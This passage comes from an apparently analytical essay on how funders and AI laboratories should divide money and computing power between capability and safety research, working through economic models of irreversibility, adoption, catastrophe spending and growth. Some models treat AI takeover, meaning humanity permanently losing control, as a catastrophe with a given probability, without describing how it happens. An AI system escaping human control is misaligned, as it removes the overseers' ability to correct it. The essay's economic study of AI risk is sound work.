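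In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of better information should make people more cautious today. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so caution may be right even in cases that fail it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it does not hold when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A foundation that has promised its donors visible results every year is in a similar position.

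Both funding and waiting can have irreversible effects. Charles Kolstad (1996) studied pollution that builds up over time. Society may be unable to remove the pollution, but it may also be unable to recover money spent on equipment to control it, so the prospect of learning more can justify either more control or less. Similarly, the fund cannot recover some of the benefit it loses by waiting. If a year's delay cut the benefit below $25 million, funding now would be better even though the study would detect any harm. Someone who thinks capability research is urgent should therefore argue that a year's delay would destroy more than 58% of its value.

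Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) showed that attitudes to risk matter too. For a common family of preferences, expecting better information justifies more caution now only when people's aversion to risk is fairly mild. People who expect to know more later also expect to handle the danger better, which can make them willing to accept more of it today. For strongly risk-averse people, this effect outweighs the reason for caution. The fund's example leaves out risk aversion by counting only average dollars, which is reasonable for a $10 million grant but less so for a catastrophe.

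### Models of adopting AI

Three economic models apply this reasoning to AI, and they differ mainly in how people learn that AI is dangerous. All three concern adoption, meaning the decision to use or release a system that already exists.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so industries should switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

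In one numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and half the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, the share of the long-run loss that a planner should weigh against each year's gain. For an industry where the damage would be three times its output, and where the new technology improves by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old, the long-run loss is worth about 193 years of output. Taking 0.5% of that gives nearly a year's output, far more than the industry could gain by switching early.

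The best path of adoption is therefore very slow. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. By the paper's formula, about 3% of industries should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption, though still a gradual one. If the size of the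 damage is unknown, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

These dates depend on the chosen parameters, and Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the right values. The result also depends on the assumption that learning happens at the same speed no matter how many industries adopt the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave experiments with early adoption to future work.

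Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, a regulator learns about harm by watching people use AI. Gans assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so the regulator learns nothing if nobody uses it.

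Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. With no prospect of learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the chance is 30%. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then stop using it, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so adoption is worthwhile overall. With these figures, it stays worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 39%. (The January 2024 version prints a more generous threshold, which does not follow from the payoffs it sets out.)

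The table compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate if learning were impossible. An optimist is a regulator who would adopt AI based on present information, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn about harm | Society can stop using AI | Society cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
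| In a laboratory, however few people use it | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists need not change |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case belongs at the bottom right. Gans accepts that delay makes sense there, but argues that a laboratory may miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

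*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can let a limited number of people use a system before full release, which the paper calls beta testing. The chance of learning about the system's risks grows with the number of testers until it reaches certainty. In this model, society should release the system to everyone at once if the expected harm to others is low, but if it is high, society should test the system on a limited group and then either release it fully or withdraw it. Without regulation, developers test on too many people, because they are more optimistic than the public and do not bear most of the harm.

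Regulators might correct this by taxing the damage, but a developer who expects no damage expects to pay no tax. Regulators could instead tax the damage they expect, adjusted for the developer's optimism. That requires knowing what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. Limited liability adds another problem, since a company can't pay for damage much larger than its revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the maximum size of the test and then decide for itself whether to allow release. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on small groups of customers in this way since 2015.

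All of this assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the test, as Guerreiro and colleagues state. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot running on the developer's own servers, but a test that releases the model's parameters could not be undone.

### From adoption to research

A funder cannot apply these results directly, because research grants come before adoption and do not control it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the industries can go back to the old technology, but a fund cannot take back a published training method. Publication is also more sudden than adoption, since an economy can move from 3% to 29% adoption over ten years and stop if something goes wrong, while a paper is published all at once.

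The order of adoption does carry over to research funding. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox that lets industries with low potential damage adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date. A fund could do the same with research areas. It might fund work on running small models on old hardware now, and delay grants for making frontier models better at finding security holes.

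Research is closer to laboratory learning than adoption is, because a team can develop a method and test it privately before releasing it. This gives the fund an option missing from the table of cases. In the case where only doing the work reveals the harm, funding now is worth $20 million and waiting is worth $12 million. But if the fund pays for the work now and the team holds the result for a year while others test it, the fund can publish the method only if it proves harmless. This option is worth $40 million if nothing leaks, or $35 million if the result has a 25% chance of leaking during the year.

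A laboratory can show what a method does but may not show what people will do with it. A team might establish that a new training method halves the cost of a model and still not know whether criminals or hospitals would benefit more. Gans's case for learning by use is strongest for questions like this, but his case for faster adoption is strongest when people can stop adoption, which they cannot do after publication.

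Gans also offers an argument for some capability grants. If the dominant way of building AI turns out to be harmful, regulators can switch only if another method exists and works well enough. Companies tend to concentrate on a few approaches, so public money for neglected ones keeps alternatives available. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and later developers followed the same path. Grants for neglected methods create option value instead of using it up, but only if those methods are safer. Gans later complicated the argument in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), where he reports that there can be a motive to put more resources into a harmful technology, contrary to common intuitions about diversification.

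### Grants that keep the choice open

The fund can write some of this into its contracts, most simply by paying in stages. Suppose the first stage of a project produces a tenth of its benefit or harm and shows whether the project is harmful. If it is harmless, the fund gets $6 million of benefit from the first stage and $45 million from the rest, which arrives a year late. If it is harmful, the fund stops after $14 million of damage. The staged grant is worth 0.8 × 51 − 0.2 × 14, or $38 million, compared with $20 million for paying everything at once.

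Funding in stages works only if the fund will actually stop. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how companies adopt AI, Tewari (2026) notes that a sequence of decisions is an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to stop, a limited loss and a real decision to make later. (Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and such firms routinely pay in stages.) A board that has hired staff, announced the project and praised it in its annual report will find reasons to continue. It helps to write down in advance which results would end the funding, and to give the decision to people who did not approve the first stage.

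A credible right to stop funding isn't enough if someone else can continue the project. A promising first stage attracts investors, and the team may take the project to a company when the fund withdraws. If this happened to every harmful project, the staged grant would be worth only $12.8 million, less than paying for everything at once. The staged grant is better only if the chance that someone else finishes an abandoned project is below about 71%. Milestones are another problem because they usually measure whether a method works. Success with a dangerous capability should worry the board, so each review also needs a test for harm.

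Pilots can also fail because they are too small to reveal anything. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting only when the value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost, and high uncertainty alone does not justify one. If Gans's rule applied to research, a pilot a tenth of the full size would have only a 10% chance of revealing the harm. The staged grant would then be worth $15.3 million, less than funding the whole project. Staging would be better only if the pilot were larger than about 29% of the project, and the best size would be around 64%, which is too large for a pilot in the usual sense. Uninformative pilots are a danger in AI research because some abilities appear only in large models. Testing a training method on a small model might show that it is cheaper without revealing much about what it could do at the frontier.

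Delaying publication keeps the largest choice open, because the work can be done now and released later or not at all. A year's delay forgoes some benefit, and the result may leak or a rival may find it first. Secrecy can also undermine the reason for waiting, which is to find problems before release, because it excludes outside researchers who may notice a danger that the paper's authors missed. Sharing the method with a few testers under contract would partly make up for this, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

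Universities will resist too, because students and young researchers need publications to get jobs. The fund would have to agree on the delay before the work starts and set a date when the delay ends unless the reviewers object. A funder that requires grantees to open-source everything, as Foresight does, cannot delay publication.

Conditions on release are the usual alternative. A contract might forbid the team to publish a model's parameters until it passes certain tests, and make the team repay the grant if it breaks the rule. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is harmful, and the board thinks 20%. If the team must repay a $10 million grant only when a released model proves harmful, it expects to lose $100,000 by releasing the model, while the board expects $28 million of harm. A larger penalty would not help much, because a university group could not pay it. Guerreiro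 and colleagues found the same problem with taxes, and their answer fits here too. The fund or an independent panel should decide on release before anything is public, since the fund could not order a withdrawal afterwards.

Even then, the contract binds only the people who signed it, and the fund can't extend it to everyone else. A test is also easier to pass when the team knows it in advance, but the fund can use tests that the team hasn't seen.

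The imaginary fund must spend its $100 million within one year, so it can't stage payments over three years or save money for a project that becomes safer to fund next year. If unspent money goes back to the treasury, the board will see waiting as losing its budget and will fund capability projects that it ought to hold. Permission to carry money over would remove that pressure. Without it, the board can still wait on project A by moving that project's $10 million to work that doesn't need to wait, such as project B or the tests that would help next year's board decide about A.

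## How much safety spending models of growth and catastrophe support

A board that takes money from a project that can wait still has to decide how much safety work to buy. Economists who study catastrophes use the same rule for this as they do for road safety and clean air. Society should spend on safety until people would give up only a dollar of consumption for the reduction in risk that the last dollar buys. The models below share this rule, but they differ on how well spending works and on whether faster progress makes the world more or less dangerous.

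### The rule for one person

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects how people treat small risks. At that rate, someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, and avoiding a 1% chance is worth $100,000. Spending $100,000 would take more than a year's national income per person (about $85,000), but it would protect the rest of a person's life, which may be 40 years or more.

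Few programmes can eliminate a risk entirely, though. In the next table, safety work can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and each $10,000 spent per person halves the removable risk that remains.

| Total spending per person | Risk removed by the last $10,000 | Value of that cut | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.25 points | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.125 points | $12,500 | $17,500 |
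| $30,000 | 0.063 points | $6,250 | $13,750 |
| $40,000 | 0.031 points | $3,125 | $6,875 |

The third $10,000 costs more than it brings, so spending should stop at $20,000, or at about $18,000 if people can pay in smaller steps. Total benefits still cover total costs at $40,000, so a planner who compares only those totals would approve twice as much spending as is worthwhile.

The table also assumes that everyone pays. An American who paid $10,000 alone would get about a 340-millionth of the protection in the first row, so hardly anyone will pay voluntarily.

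### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the rule to AI. He models a single catastrophe that may happen about ten years from now. Until then, people can give up part of their income to make it less likely. Companies develop AI in any case, and the safety money comes out of consumption, not capability research.

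In this setting the rule becomes

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million counts as about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers low, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Safety should then get a little under 2% of national income.

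Effectiveness isn't a constant, however, because the easiest cuts in risk come first. The full model therefore uses a curve:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's national income would remove. The exponent n is total safety spending, measured in years of national income. Jones sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, and he gives no weight to people who are not yet born.

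The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of income and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is two thirds of the largest reduction that spending could achieve. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
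| Starting risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% / 80% of the risk | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| A year's income removes 20% / 80% of the removable part | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| Catastrophe due in 5 / 20 years | 16.9% / 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The best budget drops most when the two assumptions about how well spending works are changed. More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget, though. If spending a year's income would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best budget falls to 12.5%, because a smaller budget then removes most of that risk.

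Under the baseline assumptions, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth of safety (Jones's shortcut gives about $3). If it bought less than $1 worth, spending should be zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, that happens if the starting risk is under about 0.24%, if money can remove less than about 12% of that risk, or if spending a year's income would remove less than about 15% of the removable part.

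Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best safety budget averaged 8.1% of national income. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% in 65%. When starting risks ranged up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%. The higher range is easy to defend because the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

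Those averages assume that each society knows its own circumstances. A real planner has to pick one budget without knowing whether safety spending works. If spending has a 50% chance of working as in the baseline and otherwise does nothing, each dollar is worth half as much on average. This has the same effect as halving the starting risk, so the best budget is 8.3%. The best budget falls to 5.9% if the chance that spending works is 40%, and to zero if that chance is below about 24%.

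### How far to trust the large numbers

In Stanford's account of this work, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US national income at more than $310 billion a year. That is more than the $240 billion roughly estimated earlier for research at all the frontier laboratories, and nearly 20 times the estimated $16 billion or so that laboratories and charitable funders together spend on safety.

Jones supports figures of this size by pointing to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its income in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The analogy is weak, though. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and nobody can yet measure how much a safety paper reduces the chance of a catastrophe, whereas people could measure within weeks how much closing restaurants reduced infections.

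How quickly returns to safety spending fall matters more than the analogy. In Jones's formula, after ten years of spending 1% of national income, or a tenth of a year's income in total, the last dollar is still about 93% as effective as the first. The field would have to grow nearly twentyfold with almost no fall in returns, which is hard to believe when it is already short of trained researchers. If returns were logarithmic instead, and an extra dollar bought $4.20 of safety at today's $16 billion, the best total would be about $68 billion, or 0.2% of national income. That is about four times today's spending but far less than 1% of income.

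Competition between laboratories matters less than the shape of the curve. If faster racing cancels 30% of every safety gain, roughly as in Gan's race model, Jones's baseline falls from 15.8% to about 12%.

A break-even test doesn't need the curve. It gives the smallest cut in risk that would justify a given budget. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A national programme costing $10 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by one in 340,000. If the starting risk is 1%, that is about 1/3,400 of the risk. For the imaginary fund's whole $100 million, the required cut is one in 34 million.

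Supporters of almost any serious safety project could claim that it passes, so the test is a poor way to choose between projects. The test also applies to harm. A $10 million capability grant that raised the chance of catastrophe by one in 340 million would do $10 million of expected damage, and no reviewer can detect a change that small. The test can show that safety spending isn't obviously wasteful, but a board still has to compare projects.

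### Risk aversion and the appeal of abundance

Jones's spending model leaves out the benefits of AI. Someone who expects AI to make everyone very rich might accept a good deal of risk from it. How much depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total gain from getting richer has a ceiling.

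The table gives the largest chance of death a person should accept from a machine that will either make them richer for life or kill them at once. For this person, a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption, which is roughly what $10 million spread over 40 years implies.

| Risk aversion | For ten times the consumption | For unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 34% | Anything short of certain death |
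| γ = 2 | 17% | 18% |
| γ = 3 | 10% | 10% |

In lecture slides, Jones (2025) reports a similar pattern from a fuller model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. People with γ = 1 accept up to a 33% chance that AI kills everyone. When γ is 2 or 3, they accept at most 2%, partly because people in that model expect to get richer even without AI.

The limit rises again if AI also cures diseases. Even people with γ = 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved their death rate, since it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. This is the best argument for capability research in these models, but it applies only to people alive now. Extinction, unlike cancer, would also prevent future generations from existing, so anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept a far lower risk.

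Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a planner who acts for all of humanity and must decide whether to build AI that can do every valuable job better than people. In their best case, the economy grows as fast as the stock of computers and robots, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. In their bad cases, the AI takes over and humanity dies out, at once or much later. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to avoid that danger. If the danger cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build the system.

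That last result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit, as in the first row of the table. Even then, the planner would pay large sums for safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research. They regard their results as conservative because they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Their argument has an advantage over any single figure because it doesn't depend on γ being exactly 2 or 3. But willingness to pay is the value of removing a risk, so it justifies a research budget only if the research removes some of that risk.

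### Dividing researchers as societies grow richer

Both kinds of model treat the danger as a single event. An older line of work asks how a society should divide its researchers over generations. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth* (the final version came out in 2016), begins with a game of Russian roulette. In each period, research makes people richer by a fraction g, except for a small chance π that it kills them. People should continue the research as long as

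g > π/(1 − π) × the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption.

The value of life grows as people get richer. With γ = 2 and the same starting value of 4.5, it rises to 10 when consumption doubles and 21 when consumption quadruples. If research adds 2% to consumption in each period, the largest acceptable chance of disaster falls from 0.44% today to 0.2% and then to 0.1%. A society facing a constant 0.1% risk should therefore stop its research when it is about four times as rich as today. With γ below 1, it might never stop.

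In the fuller model, scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or save lives, and β measures how strongly life-saving goods reduce the death rate. As a society grows richer, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life is worth more relative to consumption. If consumption and life-saving goods both double, the value of safety work relative to consumption changes by a factor of about 2^(γ − 1 − β). With γ at 2 and β at 0.25, it rises by 68%, and scientists should keep moving into safety until nearly all of them work there. If γ is 1.1 instead, it falls by 10%, and they should move out of safety. A constant split remains best only when γ equals exactly 1 + β, so this model gives little support to any permanent percentage.

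Jones estimates β at no more than about 0.3, so safety's share of research should rise in the long run if γ is above 1.3. Much of the evidence suggests that γ is above 1.3, though some studies find lower values. Health's share of US research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, which fits the prediction. But health is an imperfect measure of safety research, since it includes work on knee replacements and excludes work on safer roads. Its share may also have grown for other reasons.

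In the fuller model, scientists' consumption ideas are harmless in themselves, so it is an awkward guide to AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) instead assumes that producing more consumption goods raises the yearly chance of extinction and producing more safety goods lowers it. Society at first accepts growing danger because it is poor and wants to consume. Later it is rich enough to put most of its effort into safety, and the danger declines. Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous middle period the "time of perils".

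Faster growth makes that period more dangerous but also shorter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as a counter-intuitive case for acceleration, since people may face fewer dangerous years in total. But Aschenbrenner notes that a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if the danger grows fast enough with the size of the economy and new ideas become hard enough to find. If ε is how strongly consumption raises the danger and β is how strongly safety goods lower it, doubling both kinds of goods multiplies the yearly risk by 2^(ε − β). With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the risk grows by 7%, so safety production has to grow faster than consumption to keep the risk from rising.

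In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objects to how the model treats AI. The commenter points out that extinction risk over the next 100 years seems to rise when growth accelerates. The commenter also raises Wei Dai's argument that safe advanced AI is harder to build than the unsafe kind and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety work more time to catch up. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is a time of perils, according to a *Summary* of his paper on the subject. He examines three arguments for it, including the Kuznets curve, and finds none of them convincing. If the danger has no end, faster growth can't bring that end sooner.

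### When standing still is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reworks Aschenbrenner's earlier argument and criticises models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe. If nuclear weapons or engineered viruses already exist, a society that stands still faces their risk every year, indefinitely. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. Progress can lower the total risk by producing defences sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for them.

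How much speed helps depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up with the time spent at a level of technology, so a society that passes through the level in half the time runs half the risk. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes with each advance. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the argument that doing a dangerous experiment earlier doesn't change its danger, so bringing forward the same experiments leaves total step risk unchanged. But if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimenting, hurrying increases the total.

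Suppose a dangerous stretch of technology has a state risk of 1% a year. Its total step risk is 10% if crossing it takes ten years, and doubles each time the crossing time is halved.

| Years taken | Total state risk | Total step risk | Sum | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 20 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 22% |
| 40 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% | 35% |

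The last column is lower than the sum because a catastrophe can happen only once. Ten years is the safest pace, and a society moving more slowly than that would become both richer and safer by speeding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and can easily be high. In an earlier draft (2024), they add that acceleration usually raises the risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself contributes enough danger. Goff (2025), explaining the model, points out that even when acceleration lowers the long-run risk, it can raise the short-run risk and shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

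Policy failure is a realistic possibility in AI. On the Kuznets curve, risk eventually falls only if somebody spends more on safety as society gets richer, and competing companies have weak reasons to do so.

A more basic difficulty for a funder is that this work concerns the overall speed of technology. Gan observes that it treats technology as one-dimensional, whereas a funder chooses between directions. If dangerous AI is six years away and adequate safeguards are ten years away, people are exposed for four years. Doubling the speed of everything cuts the exposure to two years. Doubling the speed of capability research alone brings the danger three years closer, so exposure rises to seven years. Doubling the speed of safety research alone brings the safeguards a year before the danger, so there is no exposure. The case for faster progress in general is therefore a poor reason to choose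 an 80/20 split over a 20/80 one.

### Two research paths

Funding several kinds of capability research keeps an alternative open if one turns out badly. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans explains when concentrating the money works better.

Two versions of a technology compete over two periods. Scientists choose which version to improve, and each success raises that version's quality by a fixed step. Each version has the same probability, at most one half, of being harmful, and people learn whether it is harmful by using it. Harm per use is at least one quality step and at most two, so a version that has advanced by only one step isn't worth using if it proves harmful.

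Suppose each step is worth 10 and the harm subtracts 15. Version A has advanced one step and proved harmful in use. It is now worth −5, so society should abandon it as it stands. Version B hasn't advanced at all, and its safety is unknown. If scientists advance A again, it will be worth 20 − 15, or 5. If they advance B instead and its chance of harm is 40%, it will be worth 10 − 0.4 × 15, or 4, on average. It is therefore better to put more scientists on A than on B, as long as B's chance of harm is above one third. B should still get some scientists, because in Gans's model the first ones on each path achieve the most.

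Gans's argument depends on the technology's benefits eventually exceeding its harm. If the harm were 25, A would still be worth −5 after its second step. If harm were always 1.5 times quality, the second step would take A from −5 to −10. An AI system's potential for damage probably grows with its abilities, so the argument fits a polluting engine much better than it fits an AI system that helps people build weapons.

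Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm after the fact often works better than banning or limiting a technology in advance. Liability makes companies take account of harm that they only suspect, while leaving both paths open. The finding assumes that companies can switch versions freely in every period, but his own examples only partly fit this assumption. Manufacturers did replace leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but the world took decades to start moving from petrol cars to electric ones.

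Publishing research makes switching even harder. If 40% of A's users are anonymous or beyond the reach of any court, they can keep using A after everyone else has stopped, and society loses 5 each time they do. Irreversibility also makes B less valuable, since an alternative helps only if people can switch to it. Liability after the fact can therefore work for a model that stays on a company's servers, but it is a weak safeguard for a published method, for which a test before publication remains better.

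### Fixed shares

Setting a fixed percentage for safety avoids this modelling. The proposal mentioned earlier, to give safety and ethical use at least a third of AI research budgets, came from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2024, according to Gan. They argue that safety deserves resources on a scale comparable with capability. The exact fraction is a judgement rather than a figure calculated from a model.

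OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023. Gan describes it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, over four years, for work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The words "to date" matter because the industry grows so quickly. If a company reserves 20 of its 100 units of computing power for four years, while its total doubles every year, the reserved units come to about 5% of all the computing it uses in that time.

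OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A promised share is therefore of little use unless it applies to current budgets and the company publishes what it spent, as Anthropic did for one week in July 2026.

The next table puts the proposals on one scale, using the earlier estimate of $240 billion a year for the frontier laboratories' research.

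| Proposal | Safety spending per year | Share of US national income |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory matches Anthropic's 6% | $14 billion | 0.05% |
| 20% of research spending | $48 billion | 0.15% |
| A third of research spending | $80 billion | 0.26% |
| Jones's lower benchmark | $310 billion | 1% |
| Average of Jones's simulations | about $2,500 billion | 8.1% |

Even spending a third of the laboratories' budgets on safety would cost much less than Jones's lower benchmark, though close to the $68 billion that the same reasoning supports if returns fall logarithmically. This agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that a third is not an extreme demand.

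Under logarithmic returns, each safety share also implies a judgement about the relative value of the two fields. One third is the best share if making the capability field 1% larger is worth twice as much as making the safety field 1% larger. A 20% share is best if it is worth four times as much, and Anthropic's 6% is best if it is worth about 16 times as much. People who find it hard to defend a percentage may find it easier to say which of these comparisons they believe.

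The best split for one funder can differ from the best split for the whole industry. If a third of the industry's spending should go to safety and 6% does, the imaginary fund should give all its money to safety, because $100 million would raise the industry's share by only about 0.04 percentage points. The 20/80 split, which gives 80% to safety, comes closest to that. A board that prefers 80/20 must believe either that 6% is already too much or that its own capability projects are unusually good.

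### Spending a charitable endowment over time

A foundation with an endowment also has to decide how fast to spend its safety money. Saved money earns interest, but it may be spent too late to help. If investments earn 5% a year and there is a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives before the money is spent, a dollar saved for a year has an expected value of 1.05 × 0.9, or about 95 cents.

With square-root returns, the best policy is to spend a constant share of the remaining endowment each year, equal to 1 − 1.05 × (1 − h)², where h is the yearly chance that AGI arrives. The share is about 5% if h is 5%, 15% if h is 10%, and 33% if h is 20%. Interest affects the share much less than the chance of AGI arriving does.

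In 2022, researchers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good, built a much more detailed model. In it, a single funder divides its spending between safety research and influence over the companies building AI. Both increase preparedness, and the chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, but it may get a late warning and can then spend its remaining money.

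The best schedules spent roughly 5% to 35% of the endowment a year, while actual spending was estimated at 3% at most. Spending fastest was best when AGI was likely by 2030 and safety was hard to achieve. The modellers estimated that following the best schedule would improve the chance of success by 5% to 35% over continuing at the existing pace. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement would raise a 50% chance of success to 60%.

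The gains are uncertain. An economist who reviewed the model found errors that he thought made its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after the late warning depended on whether the funder counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. The modellers replied that their main results assumed no spending at that stage. The reviewer also objected that real funders react to one another, so a foundation that spends faster may lead others to save. Another weakness is that worthwhile projects never run out in the model, although each extra dollar does less good.

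The general direction is easier to accept than the percentages, since anyone who expects AGI soon has little reason to save. The imaginary fund cannot save, because it must spend everything within the year. A foundation with an endowment would be right to spend that fast only if AGI were certain to arrive before the next grant round.

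## Splitting a laboratory's computing power

A foundation can spend more on safety by raising money or drawing down its endowment, but a laboratory also needs chips. Until new ones arrive, any chip it moves to safety research must come from capability research or from serving customers. Gan built a model to work out which of those two uses should lose chips, and when.

### How the model works

The model covers one laboratory during what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. This is much the same period as in the race model described earlier. It lasts 18 months if the laboratory keeps its starting split of 50% of computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The laboratory's total computing power doubles every six months.

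Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

pace of capability = φ × √(x × K)

K is total computing power, x is the share used for capability research, and φ is how productive that research is with the laboratory's best model. φ increases tenfold from start to end because better models speed up research.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

monthly growth of S = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s/5%)]

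Here s is safety's share of computing power. At the usual share, half of what the staff learn comes from models that customers are already using, so it needs no dedicated computing.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means people permanently losing control of AI.

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of capability) × e^(−S)

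State risk (from time spent) and step risk (from each advance) are both higher for more capable models. The last term is the protection from safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to S halves all later hazard, and a month of safety research at the usual 5% share reduces later hazard by about 8.3%. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If the laboratory changes nothing, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75%. Gan takes the 75% assumption from the AI Futures Project, as in the race model. The AI Futures Project also assumes that strict safety rules would lower the probability to 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the speed of safety learning at 0.086 a month to match the 40%.

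A regulator then looks for the split that makes a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory.

### Two calculations

Suppose the laboratory halves its capability research share, from 50% to 25%. Because research capacity follows the square root of computing power, the pace at any given date and capability falls to 71% of what it was. But computing power keeps doubling every six months, so research capacity doubles every 12. The capacity accumulated after t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18, the original end. At the lower share, this value must be 1.41 times as high, or 2.59, which happens at month 22.1.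 Halving the share therefore delays the end by 4.1 months. Without growth in computing power, the delay would be 7.5 months.

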